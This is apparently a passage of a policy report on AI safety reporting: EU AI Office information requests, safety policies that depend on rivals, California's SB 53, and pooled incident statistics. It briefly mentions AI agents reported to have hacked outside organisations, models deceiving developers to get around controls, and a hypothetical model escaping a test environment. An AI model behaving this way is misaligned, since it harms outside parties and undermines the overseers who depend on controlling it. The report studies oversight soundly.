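All these comparisons are between models. Even if two models are almost identical, one company may restrict which employees can use its model while the other does not. The rule on similar models does not allow anyone to infer one company's internal practices from another's.

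However, other companies' practices affect the standard that signatories must meet. The code defines "best practice" as what developers of the most advanced models accept as best, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. Signatories often have to match the state of the art. The AI Office can judge whether they do only if it knows what the leading companies are doing, so confidential reports from all of them would be useful to it. As with the water companies, the standard for everyone else may fall if a good performer's practices can no longer be seen.

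### Developers that do not sign the code

Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) explained in its guidelines how it would treat signatories and non-signatories.

The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce a fine to reflect commitments they have carried out. Developers that have not signed have to report their safety measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the office will have "less of an understanding" of how they comply.

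The Commission therefore asks non-signatories for more evidence instead of assuming that they have the same practices as their peers, or none. This avoids crediting a silent developer with the peer average, and it avoids condemning a developer that has good safety measures but objects to the code for some other reason. The extra questions still make not signing less attractive, much like the deductions for silence discussed earlier, but they work as an incentive only if the AI Office has enough staff to ask them and read the answers.

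By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. For the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the table compares who signed the code with who answered the institute's 2026 survey.

| | Answered the survey | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the safety chapter | Anthropic, Google DeepMind (through Google), OpenAI | Mistral, xAI |
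| Did not sign | Meta, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek |

Four of the nine companies either answered the survey or agreed to report under the code, but not both. An evaluator who knew only that Mistral and xAI had ignored the survey might conclude that they were unwilling to report to anyone, although both had agreed to send the AI Office detailed reports on their most advanced models. Meta answered the survey but declined to sign the code.

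A missing signature may mean that a company prefers to prove compliance in its own way, or that it does not offer an advanced model in the EU, in which case these duties do not apply to it. A developer whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

A signature is also limited evidence of what a company does. The code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. In the first year, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet met all their commitments as acting in good faith. An evaluator who saw OpenAI's name on the list in early 2026 could infer that OpenAI had promised to follow the code, but not that it already did so in full.

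### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. News reports differ on when it sent them and to whom, largely because the office asked different companies about different things.

The most precise date for when the Commission sent its requests is 24 August, given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* is consistent with this date, reporting on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission publicly confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them.

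The EU sent information requests to AI companies across the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety. The safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and how companies monitor the use of their models after release.

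It is harder to establish which companies got the safety questions. Mondaq (2026) says they "reportedly" went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient.

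The evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests is therefore good, though it is unclear from these articles whether the questions about the hacking incidents were part of the August letters or came later. The claim about Google DeepMind is weaker, since it rests on one second-hand account. Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply to Euractiv. Separately, OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions in November, which according to Uuk also covered where the incidents had affected the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

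These requests show how a regulator can act on a developer's silence without guessing what it means. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required form about their training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores such a formal request can eventually be fined.

Virkkunen said the office had not sent safety requests to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some of them. The European Commission describes technical talks with developers during the year before enforcement began. A company that received no safety questions may therefore have already told the office a great deal. An outsider could easily be wrong to treat a request as a sign of poor safety, or the lack of one as a sign of good safety.

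### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies allow weaker safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. The usual argument is that one company can do little to reduce the total risk by holding back if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere.

Companies revise these policies often. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dated between April and September 2025, and at least one of the four has since rewritten its policy. The table describes clauses from 2025 and what each company would need to know to apply its own clause.

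| Company | How rivals matter | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its safeguards if another developer has a highly capable model without comparable ones | That model's capabilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic | It may lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection | The rival's capabilities, including unreleased ones, and its safeguards |
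| Google DeepMind | Its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones | What most relevant companies actually do |
| Meta | Its thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe | What other models and tools can already do |

Meta's test is the easiest to apply from outside, because a company can try out other developers' public models without knowing how those developers protect them. But the company could miss a more capable model that a rival keeps for internal use.

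OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to confirm rigorously that a rival lacks comparable safeguards before lowering its own. The company must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI could test some safeguards by trying to jailbreak the rival's public model, but it could not test protection against theft this way. If the rival reported nothing about that protection, its silence would not be rigorous confirmation that the protection was missing.

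Anthropic's 2025 clause, which appeared in a footnote, added that if the company lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The new version made a commitment to delay development depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead in the race. To apply this condition, Anthropic needs to know how capable its rivals' best models are, which may be unreleased.

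A clause that depends on a single rival is also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a company assesses eight rivals that all have a certain safeguard, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that each one lacks it. If the errors are independent, the company has a 57% chance of making at least one. A clause that depends on what most of the industry does is less sensitive, because a mistake about one company rarely changes the conclusion about the majority.

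A company's mistaken belief that a silent rival has weak security can become true. If the company relaxes its own security as a result, the rival may see this and do the same. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits the damage only if OpenAI judges the rival correctly. If it believed the rival had no protection, almost any protection would satisfy the promise.

A signatory to the EU code cannot rely only on what its rivals do. It may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and it must justify that determination to the AI Office. However, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it might still try to include an argument about rivals.

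### Confidential channels in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

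The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes such deception in tests designed to bring it out. A model that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company without hurting anyone might not qualify, although other developers could learn from the incident.

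Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Few other channels deal so directly with what a company does before a public release. However, a summary covers only what the company chose to assess, and the act gives the state no power to inspect the company to see what it left out.

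Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot demand copies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents. It does not have to publish a similar report on the internal-use summaries. Outsiders may therefore learn how many serious incidents there were, but not how many developers test their models before staff use them widely.

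New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's requirements begin in January 2027. A 72-hour deadline should bring in reports sooner than a 15-day one, but companies will often know less about the cause when they report.

Developers also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. The warnings can reach the people who need them without going through a regulator, but companies outside the forum do not receive them.

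The newest arrangement is the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

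An auditor could check things that a survey cannot, such as whether a company's records show that it tested a model before giving staff access. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. If each auditor uses its own idea of adequate controls, clean results at different companies will be hard to compare. The companies also choose their auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

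### Comparison with other industries

The table compares three of the AI channels with the aviation and nuclear programmes described earlier.

| Channel | Recipient | Protection | Compulsory? | Verification | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reports | AI Office | Confidential, but the Commission can fine the company | Yes, by law | The office can demand documents and test models | Talks with individual developers |
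| California reports | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law | Yes | No inspection power in the act | Annual combined report on incidents from 2027 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | Agreement between members | No | No known outside checks | Warnings to members |
| Aviation (ASRS) | NASA | Names removed, some penalties waived | No | Analysts may call the reporter, but NASA does not verify reports | Safety alerts and a public database |
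| Nuclear power (INPO) | Industry body | Ratings unpublished | In practice, yes | Regular visits to every plant | Detailed report to the plant, ratings to other chief executives |

In the EU, one office both receives reports and enforces the law. American aviation divides these roles between NASA and the FAA. California partly separates them, because the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general seeks penalties, but both are part of the same state government.

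The AI laws protect a developer's secrets better than they protect the developer from punishment. SB 53 has no equivalent of the penalty waivers for pilots, and a developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which offers some reassurance, but the code does not promise leniency. A developer that is unsure whether an event counts as an incident may therefore have more reason to decide that it does not than to report it.

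On the other hand, companies cannot decline to join, as most of the railroads did. If a regulator knows which developers the law covers, it can at least ask those that filed nothing why. But a company that says it had no incidents may only have failed to notice them.

The EU goes furthest on verification. Under the code, a developer's report on a model must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. If one in ten samples shows a serious flaw in the test, five random samples have a 41% chance of including at least one such sample, and 50 have a chance of more than 99%. This lets the office check some of a developer's conclusions without visiting it, but only if the developer actually chooses the samples at random.

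Samples from a test do not show whether the company restricts staff access or acts on warnings from its monitoring systems. INPO's teams can discover such things because they watch people work. The AI Office can evaluate models and ask for documents about internal practices, but that falls short of having experienced staff from other companies spend days at the site.

Feedback is the weakest part of the AI arrangements. NASA can warn an airport about a confusing sign soon after a pilot reports it. California's combined report will come out once a year, so other developers may read about a January incident too late for it to be of much use. The Frontier Model Forum can pass on warnings faster, but it has no duty to send them to non-members, and those companies may have the smallest safety teams.

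### Pooling reports from a few developers

A combined report protects individual companies well when it covers many of them. When it covers only a few, it can reveal a company's identity, hide the company that matters most, or do the first for some readers and the second for others.

Suppose four developers each report one serious incident in a year and a fifth reports 16. The average is four, so a reader might conclude that all five have a moderate problem, when four have a small one and one has a large one. The median is one, which hides the fifth developer. An evaluator who used either figure to judge a sixth developer that did not report would learn almost nothing about how likely it is to resemble the fifth.

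The state could publish more detail, such as "four companies had fewer than five incidents and one had more than ten". This would reveal an outlier but put all five companies under suspicion. The four with one incident each would then have a reason to publish their own figures. Once they did, anyone could subtract their four incidents from the total of 20 and work out that the fifth company had 16. The companies' disclosures would undo the anonymity through the same unravelling described earlier, even though the state had kept its promise.

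Year-to-year changes in the total can also identify a company. If a sixth developer becomes subject to the law and the total rises from 20 incidents to 32, readers will suspect that the newcomer had about 12. They could be wrong, because the other five may have had more incidents than the year before, but the newcomer could not correct them without revealing its own number.

Statistical agencies have standard ways of preventing such disclosures. One is to withhold a figure if too few firms contributed to it or if a single firm accounts for most of it. In the example, one developer accounts for 80% of the incidents, so applying this rule could keep the total from the public.

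Another method is to add random noise to the total. To conceal whether one company had 16 incidents or none, the noise has to be roughly that large. Noise of that size would hardly matter in a national total of 20,000 workplace accidents, but in a total of 20 it could make a bad year look like a good one.

Reporting the causes of incidents is often safer than reporting on the companies involved. A statement that several incidents began when a test environment was accidentally connected to the internet would help other developers check their own environments without identifying who made the mistake. But if newspapers have already covered an incident, readers may recognise it and learn further details from the supposedly anonymous report.

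The regulator does not face this problem because it knows which company filed each report. It can see that one developer had 16 incidents and ask whether its controls are worse or its monitoring is better. Rivals, customers and independent evaluators cannot do this from the pooled figure because they do not know which developer to ask.
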